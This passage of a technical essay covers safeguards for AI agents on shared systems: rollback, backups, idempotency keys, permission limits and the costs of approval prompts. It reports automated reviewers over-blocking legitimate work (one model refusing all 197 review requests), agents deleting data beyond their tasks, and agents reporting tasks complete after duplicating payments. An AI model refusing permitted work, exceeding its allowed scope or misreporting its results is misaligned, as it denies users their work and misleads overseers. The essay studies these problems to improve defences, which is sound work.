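where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how much the agent has cut off, and *β* sets how much that matters. Their measure of *d*, relative reachability, looks at every possible state of the world and averages how much harder each has become to reach than in a comparison state. Suppose a room holds two vases, each whole or broken. Breaking one puts half of all states out of reach, so *d* is 0.5, and breaking both makes it 0.75. A simpler measure, which only considers whether the agent can return to where it was, gives the maximum penalty for one vase or a hundred.

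The choice of comparison state matters a great deal when the agent isn't alone. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once someone eats it. Restoring a snapshot over Ben's work is the same error, since both treat every later change as damage. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its last step, so the agent isn't penalized when the customer eats the sushi.

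A training penalty on irreversible actions makes an agent less likely to choose them, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. Krakovna and colleagues intend this, because some tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Once training is over, however, the penalty doesn't check individual actions. A run-time rule checks every call, whatever the agent prefers, and an administrator can change it in an afternoon without retraining the agent. Because the rule can't weigh an irreversible action against the benefit of the task, a person needs to authorize those the task requires.

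### Searching for an inverse

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks at run time whether an action can be reversed, instead of relying on one fixed label per tool. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse the change, given the current state of the system. If it finds none that is good enough, it blocks the call.

The search uses a hand-written description of how the tools relate to one another, with five kinds of relation:

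| Relation | Score for the step |
|---|---|
| Another action reverses this one | *w* |
| Another action reverses it if a condition holds now | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action compensates for it, with some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up for good | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here *w*, between 0 and 1, is the writer's confidence in the entry. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR rejects anything below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.9, an action whose compensation loses 10% scores 0.81 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.72 and is rejected.

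POLAR improves on a registry because it can pass or fail the same tool depending on circumstances, and it gives a specific reason for each refusal. But it depends on human judgment just as much as a registry does. If the writer forgets to record that an action has an outside effect, POLAR may approve the action. It also never runs the reversing sequence to check whether it works.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had classed processing returns as an outside effect and blocked 150 of that model's attempts to do it, although customers routinely ask to return goods.

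The search may contribute little to the gains. In another airline test, Kang and colleagues removed every relation except exact reversal. The airline's description contained no exact reversals, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 with the full search. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes may do better when it can make hardly any. The scores also don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

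POLAR's search also ends before the action runs. At 10:01, it could correctly find that setting the GPU limit back to 8 reverses the agent's edit, but that result wouldn't account for what Ben did at 10:20. Whatever carries out the undo at 10:45 therefore has to check the file again.

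## Snapshots, soft deletes and separate backups

Nobody knows in advance which of an agent's actions will be the mistaken one, so the storage system has to keep copies of earlier data all the time. Five common methods do this, and each covers a different kind of loss:

| Method | Accident it covers best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | The agent deletes a file or disk, and someone notices soon | Overwritten files |
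| Object versioning | The agent saves a bad version over a good one | Sets of files that have to match each other |
| Snapshot | The agent damages many files at once | Changes since the last snapshot, and loss of the storage itself |
| Point-in-time restore | The agent wipes tables inside a running database | Anything outside the database |
| Backup under separate credentials | The agent deletes the data and every copy in the same account | Changes since the last backup |

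A soft delete hides data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. The data stays where it was, so recovery is quick. With object versioning, the storage service keeps the old version whenever a program overwrites a file, and an ordinary deletion only adds a marker that hides the file.

A snapshot records a whole disk or folder at one moment. Most systems use copy-on-write, so a snapshot takes seconds to make and needs little space at first. But it usually sits on the same storage as the original, so deleting that storage can delete both. PocketOS's founder believed this had happened to him.

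Point-in-time restore uses the transaction log, where a database records each change. If an agent empties a bookings table at 14:32:10, an administrator can load last night's full copy into a new database and replay the log up to 14:32:09. The administrator can then copy the missing bookings into the live database without losing any that customers have made since.

The last method is to store copies in an account that the agent's credentials can't change. The safest arrangement is for the backup program to fetch the data from production, so that no production machine needs a password for the backups. Of the five methods, only this one reliably protects data from an agent that has found an administrator's token.

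### Two routes to the same deletion

Until April 2026, Railway's 48-hour wait covered only deletions made in the dashboard. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had always relied on the API to carry out instructions immediately.

This made sense when people clicked buttons and only tested scripts called the API. An agent can misjudge a situation as a person can, but it works through the API, so the PocketOS agent bypassed the protection that Railway had built for human error.

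Railway changed the API within days, and Railway's *Changelog #0288* states that volume deletions made through the API are now delayed by 48 hours too. The company also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups.

A safeguard has to cover the route that agents use, so it is best placed in the storage service itself, which the website, the command-line tool and the API all go through. A team can check its systems by listing every way to delete a resource and trying each one on a throwaway copy. The list should include commands inside the database, since the Railway customer who lost data to `DROP SCHEMA` needed a point-in-time restore rather than a deletion delay.

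### Deleting and purging

Purging data erases it permanently, often before its waiting period has ended. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent deletes old files, finds the disk just as full because the files are still in the bin, and empties the bin. Each step makes sense, but emptying the bin removes the only way to recover files the agent deleted by mistake.

Deleting files and purging them permanently should require different accounts. The agent's account can delete files, and a separate program purges them when their retention period ends. A named person can purge a file earlier for a good reason. Amazon's S3 storage service supports this division by requiring different permissions to delete a file and to permanently delete one of its stored versions.

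The agent's account also shouldn't be able to shorten the waiting period, turn off versioning or delete snapshots, because each of these can make data unrecoverable, just as a purge does. An administrator might overlook these permissions because they look like settings.

### How long the waiting period should be

A soft delete helps only if someone notices the loss in time. As a rough model, suppose that the time until someone notices is random and follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*. If the waiting period is *W*, the chance of noticing too late is

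exp(−*W*/*m*).

The table applies this to a 48-hour wait and also gives the wait needed to reduce the chance to 5%, which is about three times *m*:

| Average time to notice | Chance of noticing too late, with a 48-hour wait | Wait needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2% | 36 hours |
| 24 hours | 14% | 3 days |
| 30 days, for a dataset checked about once a month | 94% | 90 days |

These figures are illustrative because the averages are assumed. The exponential model also treats every hour alike, although offices close at weekends. If an agent deletes a file at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour wait ends on Sunday afternoon, before anyone is back at work. Regular use can shorten the wait needed. For example, if a program reads a dataset on the first of every month and reports an error when the data is missing, 32 days is enough and 90 is excessive.

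The period should therefore fit how often people or programs use the data. Forty-eight hours is reasonable for a database behind a busy website, where customers complain within minutes, but much too short for a research archive. A company can also reduce *m* by automatically notifying the owner whenever an agent deletes something, which costs far less than storing deleted data for months.

### A television season and 48,000 files

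In October 2026, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit was gone. Landymore (2026) summarizes the competing accounts in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the deletion happened after the production company, Mastiff, let an AI agent onto its server. TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed human error and denied that an AI agent had "acted independently." Her wording doesn't rule out an agent that acted on somebody's instructions.

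It is unclear whether this was an agent accident. But Lindqvist also said the big problem was a backup that didn't work, which would have been just as true if an employee had deleted the files. The raw footage survives, so Mastiff can edit the season again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to the following year.

Lindqvist didn't explain what was wrong with the backup. Backups commonly fail because the backup program stopped running months ago, or because it copies a folder that nobody uses any more. These faults stay hidden until someone tries to restore the data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that rollback be a tested recovery procedure instead of an informal instruction. For a production company, a test could mean restoring last night's backup to an empty machine once a month, playing a few files and recording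 how long it took. An agent could run this test if it has read-only access to the backups.

In a September 2026 case involving a copy in the wrong place, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The only source is the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

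According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of Fadilpašić (2026), *'I broke something'*, the developer was working on software for analyzing stock options and had asked the agent to make corrections on copies without touching the originals. The first ten tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test environment containing 614 Windows folders that were actually links to folders in the live project. When the agent cleaned up the test environment, it followed the links and deleted what they led to. It was supposed to delete only about 7,300 of the roughly 55,550 files it deleted.

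The project used Git, which by default keeps its history in a hidden folder inside the project, so the deletion reached that folder too. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had the files' contents. A backup copy of the repository on another server would have preserved everything the developer had sent there.

If the report is accurate, the test and live files also only appeared to be separate. An operating-system account with no permission to delete live files would have stopped the cleanup at the first link.

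### Rollback built into agent software

Some agent software takes its own snapshots as the agent works. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves the agent's conversation and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note on what went wrong. The software then restores the files and conversation from that checkpoint and adds the note.

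In one test, an agent had to repair a software library while leaving six deliberately faulty test files unchanged. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid files. Without rollback, the agent tried to recreate the faulty files but couldn't reproduce their contents, and the run failed. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, rolled back to just before the error and finished the job with its earlier repairs intact.

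Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had failed and continued each one with and without AgentRewind. The agent completed the task in 30% of runs with AgentRewind and 8% without it. These figures measure finished engineering tasks, not recovered data. The agent also received a message whenever its work failed a check, whereas after a real accident it may not know that anything is wrong.

Restoring an agent's conversation without restoring its files can be worse than not rolling back at all. Across all 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time with no rollback and 87.8% with AgentRewind. When the software restored only the conversation, success fell to 43.9%, because changes from the abandoned attempt remained in the files.

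Making frequent checkpoints used to be slow. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) observed in *DeltaBox* that one step by a programming agent changes only about 0.005% of the data on disk and 12% of the data in memory. Their sandbox therefore saves only the changes. It freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty layer on top for new ones, so a rollback only has to switch layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running program. Each checkpoint takes about 11 milliseconds and runs while the model generates its next action.

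Neither system can undo a change to a remote database. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that does this by placing a program between the agent and the database. Before a command changes any rows, the program saves their old values, and afterwards it records which rows changed. It can then reverse the agent's commands, starting with the latest. It rejects commands it couldn't reverse.

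| System | What it restores | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | Conversation and workspace files | 30% of failed runs recovered, against 8% without it |
| DeltaBox | Files and running programs in the sandbox | Rollback in 1.86 milliseconds on average; 1–2% of total time |
| Planarian | The sandbox and supported changes to a remote database | 1–3% longer to complete a task |

Planarian comes closest to what shared infrastructure needs, but its guarantee applies only when no other user affects the data the agent can read or change. On a shared database, other users often do affect that data, and reversing the agent's commands could then overwrite a colleague's later edit. The prototype also supports only database commands, so each new kind of service would need its own rules for reversal.

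*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Hermes, an agent that can save a project's files before it changes them or runs a command it recognizes as destructive. By default, it keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and 500 megabytes in total, and it skips any file larger than 10 megabytes. These limits are sensible for source code, but Hermes wouldn't save a copy of a language model with 7 billion parameters, which takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

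Rollback also can't repair a bad plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyze 95 failed runs, most of them attempts to answer research questions. The model judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. It attributed 56 to a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after a rollback.

### How a restored agent can pay twice

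Restoring an agent to a checkpoint also erases its memory of what it has done since. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob under a randomly generated reference number. The agent then crashes, and its software restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. It sees an unpaid bill, generates a new reference number and pays again. Because the reference number is new, the bank has no reason to reject the second payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

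Zheng and colleagues ran this kind of test ten times with simulated services. The restored agent repeated the action every time, but it never did so without a restoration. They had placed the checkpoint just before the action, so the result shows that restoring an agent can make it repeat an action, but not how often this happens in practice.

Banks and other services guard against repeated requests with an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns its original answer instead of acting again. An ordinary program can store the key and resend exactly the same request, but a language model writes the request again from scratch, and if it also generates a new key, the service treats the request as new.

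The same problem arises without a restore when a service carries out a request but its reply is lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested two small open-weight models in this situation. Retrying without idempotency keys duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Adding keys lowered the rate only to 45%, because only three of the twelve tasks used a service that recognized them. Those three tasks had no duplicates when keys were used.

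Better models help with part of this. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. When a reply was lost but the agent could look up whether the action had happened, the strongest models duplicated it 0.5% of the time. When the original request was merely delayed, they duplicated it 56% of the time. They checked, correctly found that the action hadn't happened yet, and retried, and then the original request also took effect. Checking more carefully can't prevent this unless the agent knows the longest possible delay.

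When Li made every service accept keys, the overall share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left out the key at first or changed it. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task, so a user who relied on its report wouldn't have known to ask for a refund.

The agent's software can manage the keys itself and keep a record of every released effect, such as a payment or an email, in a place that a rollback doesn't touch:

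1. Before a payment leaves, the software creates a key and writes it to the record with the amount and the recipient.
2. It sends the payment with that key.
3. It adds the bank's reply to the record.
4. If a restored agent requests the same payment, the software returns the recorded reply and sends nothing.

The last step requires recognizing the same payment when the wording has changed. Zheng and colleagues propose that a small model compare the two requests, ignoring details such as times and reference numbers. They haven't built this, and the comparison could treat a legitimate second payment as a duplicate if a user owes Bob $500 twice.

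A crash between the second and third steps leaves a payment in the record without a reply. *Nexus* (2026) points out that a record can't show whether such an action took effect. If the bank accepts idempotency keys, the software can safely resend the request with the original key. Otherwise, it should stop and let a person check the account.

*Cordon* (2026) avoids some of these cases by holding back outside effects until the software has checked the whole piece of work. If the agent has to start again before that point, it hasn't sent anything. This works for a summary email at the end of a job, but not for a payment whose confirmation number the agent needs for its next step.

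### Storage, full disks and privacy law

Keeping old copies of most things agents change takes little storage, because one version of a program differs little from the next. Checkpoints from training a large model take far more, because almost every number in them changes between saves. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about one terabyte per checkpoint, assuming 14 bytes per parameter for the weights and the other values needed to resume training. If a training run saves a checkpoint every hour and immediately deletes the previous one, it occupies one or two terabytes. Waiting 48 hours before each deletion raises that to about 50 terabytes, and waiting 90 days raises it to more than 2,000.

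A cluster can avoid most of this extra storage by treating routine and unusual deletions differently. The training program could have permission to purge its own hourly checkpoints immediately, keeping one a day for longer. Anything an agent deletes would always be held for a waiting period before it is purged. The extra storage would then depend on how much agents delete, which should normally be far less than what training runs discard.

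Soft-deleted files also take up space on a shared disk. When the disk fills up, jobs can fail even for people who never used an agent. Some systems respond by purging deleted files early. That keeps jobs running, but an agent that fills the disk with output can trigger a purge that destroys the copies needed to reverse its earlier mistakes. It is safer to count deleted files against their owner's storage limit, so that one person's deletions can't use up the whole group's space. The system should also show the agent when the space will become free, so that it has no reason to keep deleting files.

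Privacy law can require faster deletion. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company generally has one month to respond. A 90-day waiting period would miss that deadline, so erasure requests need a separate process, run by the account that can purge.

Removing one customer's data from every old backup may be impractical. A company can instead keep a short list of the identifiers of erased customers and delete their data again after restoring a backup. Otherwise, recovering from an agent's mistake could restore the data of people who had asked for it to be erased. The company can also encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy that key on request, which makes every copy unreadable at once. An agent with access to the keys could accidentally make a customer's data permanently unreadable, so agents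 shouldn't have that access.

Restoring a stored copy can't unsend a message, so the closest equivalent to a soft delete is a delay before sending. If the system holds an agent's outgoing mail for ten minutes, a user who notices a wrong recipient in that time can cancel it.

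## How much the safeguards slow useful work

A ten-minute hold on outgoing mail causes almost no delay for an agent that has other work to do, but it delays an agent that needs the reply by ten minutes. Most safeguards likewise hinder some tasks more than others. People spend time answering prompts while agents sit idle, and missing permissions make some tasks fail. Somebody has to write the rules and keep them current, and automated checks use computing time. People also switch off safeguards that annoy them.

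Companies that sell agents have published many of the available figures, often without explaining how they got them. The independent tests that exist tend to show larger slowdowns.

### Waiting for a person

In the approval-screen study by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 to 39 seconds to answer a prompt. Fuller screens also took more effort. The average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 27 for people who saw only a short description and 43 or 44 for those who also saw the agent's earlier steps. The response times exclude the wait before anyone looks at the prompt, which may be an hour if the user is in a meeting.

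Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to its *Beyond permission prompts*. The sandbox let Claude Code change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic does not explain how it measured the reduction, and the figure counts prompts, not time saved. The reduction would probably be smaller for an agent that manages jobs on a cluster, since nearly everything it does requires access outside the sandbox.

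Automated reviewers can answer most of the remaining prompts. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. But these people chose auto mode, and they may already have been heavier users or had work that suits an agent. The figure also doesn't account for the size of the pull requests or the time colleagues spend reviewing them.

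At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial by Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% on its own traffic. At that rate, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. If Gusto's sessions are about that long, nearly all of its denials could be mistakes, so the 10% figure isn't enough to support Anthropic's conclusion that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks.

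An independent test found many more false blocks. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. The automated reviewers blocked 10% to 37% of the actions listed as authorized in the answer key. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 37% of authorized actions and 46% of unauthorized ones, so a block was weak evidence that an action was unauthorized.

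Vague requests caused most of the trouble. A user might ask for the deletion of stale files without mentioning whose files, and the reviewer then had to guess. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request that stated its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in development that belonged to a particular person and component. They then submitted the same recorded actions again:

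| Reviewer | Authorized actions blocked: before → after | Unauthorized actions allowed: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42% → 2% | 67% → 8% |
| Codex | 10% → 3% | 92% → 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 29% → 2% | 80% → 20% |

(Claude Code's and Qwen Code's starting rates differ slightly from those in the live runs because the reviewers don't always repeat their decisions.)

The researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, and few users would state their limits so exactly. The samples are also small, with only 52 authorized actions for Claude Code. But the result is encouraging because the added sentences reduced both kinds of error, while a stricter reviewer normally reduces one and increases the other.

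Using a stronger reviewing model did not help. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5.5 the reviewer in Claude Code, it refused all 197 requests for a second-stage decision, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of office and banking tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 authorized actions.

### Asking only about actions that are hard to undo

In principle, software could also save prompts by letting the agent make any change that someone can easily reverse. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with their reversibility classes on 2,158 recorded runs, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had worked through simulated banking, office and customer-service tasks. Their program replayed each run and counted an approval point wherever a given rule would have asked the user. These are the totals for the 1,209 harmless runs, which contained no planted attacks:

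| Rule | Approval points |
|---|---|
| Ask about every change (a plain read/write rule) | 1,895 |
| Ask according to the reversibility classes | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 1,891 |
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 |

Classifying actions by reversibility did not reduce interruptions. Without its extra precautions about web visits, the system would have avoided four of 1,895 prompts. Tasks like these probably involve few restorable changes. In the harmless runs, only one action qualified for a saved copy that would have made its prompt unnecessary. Classification might reduce interruptions for a programming agent that mostly edits files under version control.

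Under any of the first three rules, an average run would have had about 1.6 prompts. Only about 120 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded would have finished without a prompt.

A replay can't show what happens after a refusal, because the recording continues as if the user had agreed. Suppose an agent asks to book a flight and the user says no. The agent might give up, so the later prompts about payment and a confirmation email would never appear, or it might suggest five other flights and cause five more prompts. A replay could therefore count too many prompts or too few. It also can't show how many tasks would have failed. Live tests can measure those failures. In one, POLAR wrongly blocked product returns in a simulated shop, and one model's score fell by more than half.

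### Tasks that fail for lack of permission

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what strict permissions cost on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Twelve agents attempted every task three times with full control of the machine. They then repeated the tasks under a policy that removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and allowed connections only to listed addresses. All twelve completed fewer tasks, and all twelve cost more to run. Three of them illustrate the range:

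| Agent's model | Change in success rate | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

The policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible, which can explain at most 7.9 percentage points of any agent's loss. Davidovich and colleagues found a permitted solution to each of the other 82. The agents often failed to find one, and they tended to run out of time or finish with a wrong answer instead of stopping early and reporting the obstacle.

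Losing administrator rights seems to have mattered most. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% when it lost only those rights, and to 53.9% under the full policy.

A company that prepares its systems well would probably lose less useful work. The agents in this test didn't know about the limits until they got error messages. Agents in the benchmark can also normally change the machine however they like, whereas a company's administrators could install the necessary software in advance. Policies fitted to each task can also reduce the loss. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent's policies as without them.

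However, fitted policies can also be wrong. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested models that read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task needs. On 100 invented office tasks, a small specially trained model left 21% of tasks without a permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 11%, but it gave 42% of tasks at least one unneeded permission, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission, and that on average at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be needed. Neither model met both conditions at any setting tested.

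If the agent can ask for a missing permission, the user gets another request instead of a failed task. Parkinson and colleagues warn that users who get many such requests are likely to approve broad permissions just to make progress.

Training an agent to use less authority doesn't have to make it less useful. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for finishing tasks and penalized it for using more authority than the tasks required. The share of runs in which it succeeded without using excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. Most of this improvement came from getting better at the tasks, since safe successes rose by 988 while cases of excess authority fell by only 109, so the experiment doesn't show that restraint causes success. The test tasks resembled the training tasks, and Tu and Tu reported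 the best of three training runs.

### Setup, upkeep and computing

In the test of automated reviewers, eight sentences about scope were enough for all 128 tasks. A team with repetitive work could also write a few rules and reuse them. If a rule takes an hour to write and test, and spares an engineer ten 30-second prompts a day, it saves five minutes a day and recovers the hour after 12 working days. If the project changes every week, the engineer would be better off answering the prompts.

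Rules also need upkeep as tools and projects change. Garner Health switched all 550 employees to Anthropic's auto mode, and its development process no longer depends on manually maintained lists of permitted commands.

An automated reviewer saves that labor but uses more computing. Anthropic says its classifier uses few extra tokens, and in August 2026 it stopped charging most subscribers for them. In a forum post, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a Codex customer reports that the reviewer accounted for far more of the month's 12,092 turns than the models the team had chosen. A review is presumably much shorter than a programming turn, so the cost may be modest.

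Reviews can also delay the agent. Noyan cites published measurements in which Claude Haiku 4.5 takes 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to start answering. If each review took that long, 500 reviews would add five to eight minutes to a session.

Limits that an agent doesn't understand may cost much more than the checks. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, the cost of running Grok 4.5 once through the 89 tasks rose from about $46 to $123 under the strict policy.

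### Safeguards that people switch off

Approval prompts that interrupt too often plausibly reduce safety, because users turn them off or write a rule that approves almost everything. Dangerous commands then run unchecked along with harmless ones. A safeguard that catches fewer mistakes but stays on could prevent more accidents.

Anthropic's figures for June 2026 suggest that many Claude Code users have done this:

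- 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts.
- 62% of users had at some time used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or call a cloud provider's API. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. Almost every rule was that broad in the first case, and about half were in the second.

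These figures don't show that a quarter of sessions were unsafe. Some users skip prompts inside a disposable copy of a system, where prompts add little. The 62% also includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" once, months ago. And Anthropic published the numbers in an article that presented auto mode as the remedy. Still, Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Before April 2026, Codex users had a similar choice between frequent approvals and full access without oversight, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

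The argument applies best to safeguards that interrupt often and are easy to turn off. It applies less well to a read-only database account, which has no effect on an agent that only reads and can't be dismissed with a click. An impatient user who has the administrator's password could still give the password to the agent.

### Amazon's "controlled friction"

In March 2026, Amazon decided to add friction to some of its engineers' work. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the company's retail website had suffered four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure on 5 March that kept shoppers from checking out. NDTV, summarizing a Business Insider report on internal documents, puts the losses at 120,000 orders in an incident on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March.

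Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site. The policy was to last 90 days and covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. To change one of these systems, engineers had to have two people review their work beforehand, document the change and get approval through an internal tool, and use an automated system that applies Amazon's reliability rules.

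This case supports adding friction in the right place. According to the internal documents, the 5 March outage followed a change that somebody had released without the formal approval process, so there was too little friction. The new reviews were compulsory, covered a limited set of systems, and came at the end of a piece of work, when an engineer could do something else while waiting. The reports date from the start of the 90 days, so they can't show whether the policy reduced outages. Treadwell described the policy as temporary and planned to invest in more durable automated safeguards at the same time.

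Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI was to blame for the incidents. The Financial Times reported that a briefing had linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes," and that a reference to AI was removed from a document before the meeting about the outages. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the newspaper's claim that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes.

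Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers didn't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

That denial contradicts the Financial Times but is compatible with the 90-day policy, which covered changes to critical systems whether a person or an AI wrote them. As with the Kiro outage, a second reviewer is about as useful whichever account is right. A colleague who knew the system might have caught either the wiki's bad advice or a faulty line of AI-written code.

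### When a pause is worth its cost

The arguments for and against friction both depend on how much a pause prevents and how much it costs. A simple rule is to ask for approval when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is unwanted, *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches an unwanted action, *L* is the loss that remains after any recovery, and *c* is the cost of the pause.

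Suppose that one action in 10,000 is unwanted, that it would cause a loss of $200,000, and that a pause costs $3. These three inputs are assumptions. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, $3 pays for 108 seconds, which is enough to read a prompt and get back to other work. For *r*, the table uses the shares of dangerous commands that the paid testers and Anthropic's classifier caught. It shows the benefit of one pause:

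| Loss after recovery | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 89% |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $2.72 | $17.80 |
| $2,000 | 2.7 cents | 17.8 cents |

When the potential loss is $200,000, a $3 pause for review is clearly worthwhile at the higher catch rate, but not quite worthwhile if the reviewer is as inattentive as the testers. Better recovery can replace many of these prompts. If soft deletes reduce the loss to $2,000, the pause is worth less than 20 cents at either rate, so letting the agent continue makes more sense.

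An automated check costs much less than $3, so it may be worth running even on actions with small losses. Having a person also check everything the classifier allows is much harder to justify. The testers caught only six more in 1,053, which makes the extra prompt worth about 11 cents when the potential loss is $200,000.

People's time is better spent on the few actions that are much riskier than average. If one in 20 plans to destroy a database the agent didn't create is a mistake, a reviewer who catches just 13.6% of those mistakes provides an expected benefit of $1,360 per plan. Each review pauses the work for a few minutes.

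The rule fails for rare losses that a company could not survive. Suppose a mistake would cost a company $50 million and bankrupt it, and the estimated chance is one in a billion per action. Under the rule, even a perfect reviewer would be worth only five cents per action. Averaging makes sense for losses that a company can absorb and expects to meet many times, but a bankrupt company can't offset the loss over later actions. Nobody can estimate such small chances reliably either, and if the real chance were one in a million, the reviewer would be worth $50 per action. It is better to deny the agent permissions that could cause such a loss, or to require two people to approve each use.

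The rule also leaves out approval fatigue and mistaken refusals. Volunteers in the approval-screen study refused 8% to 14% of legitimate requests, though they may have been unusually suspicious because half the requests were forbidden. If each wrong refusal costs $20 in lost work, that rate adds roughly $2 to $3 to the average cost of a pause.

On shared infrastructure, when one person approves an agent's action, someone else often suffers the loss if it was a mistake. If Ana's agent asks her whether it can delete a file that Ben needs, the prompt interrupts Ana, but Ben loses the file if she wrongly approves. She may reasonably find the prompts a nuisance and turn them off, so an administrator who considers both users should decide when the agent has to ask.

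### Agents left running overnight

A pause costs far more than $3 when no one is awake to respond. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, has research agents that work overnight to improve evaluation scores and leave finished pull requests for the morning. One unanswered prompt can waste most of the night.

Suppose that Ana's agent is watching her training run on 512 GPUs, and that the run crashes at 1 a.m. The agent asks whether it may restart the run from the latest checkpoint, and Ana sees the question at 8 a.m. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, seven idle hours cost

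7 × 512 × $2 = $7,168.

If the run saves a checkpoint every hour and keeps the old ones, a mistaken restart loses at most about an hour of computation, worth $1,024. The pause costs more than that, so Ana should authorize the restart before she leaves, even if she doesn't much trust the agent's judgment. She should also limit the number of restarts, since a fault that crashes the run every ten minutes could otherwise waste the whole night.

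Deleting her checkpoints is different, because it could destroy weeks of work. A prompt is no use there, since nobody will answer it until morning. The agent should have no permission to delete them, and it can carry on with other work if it needs more space. An administrator could set up the night like this:

| Action | Treatment overnight |
|---|---|
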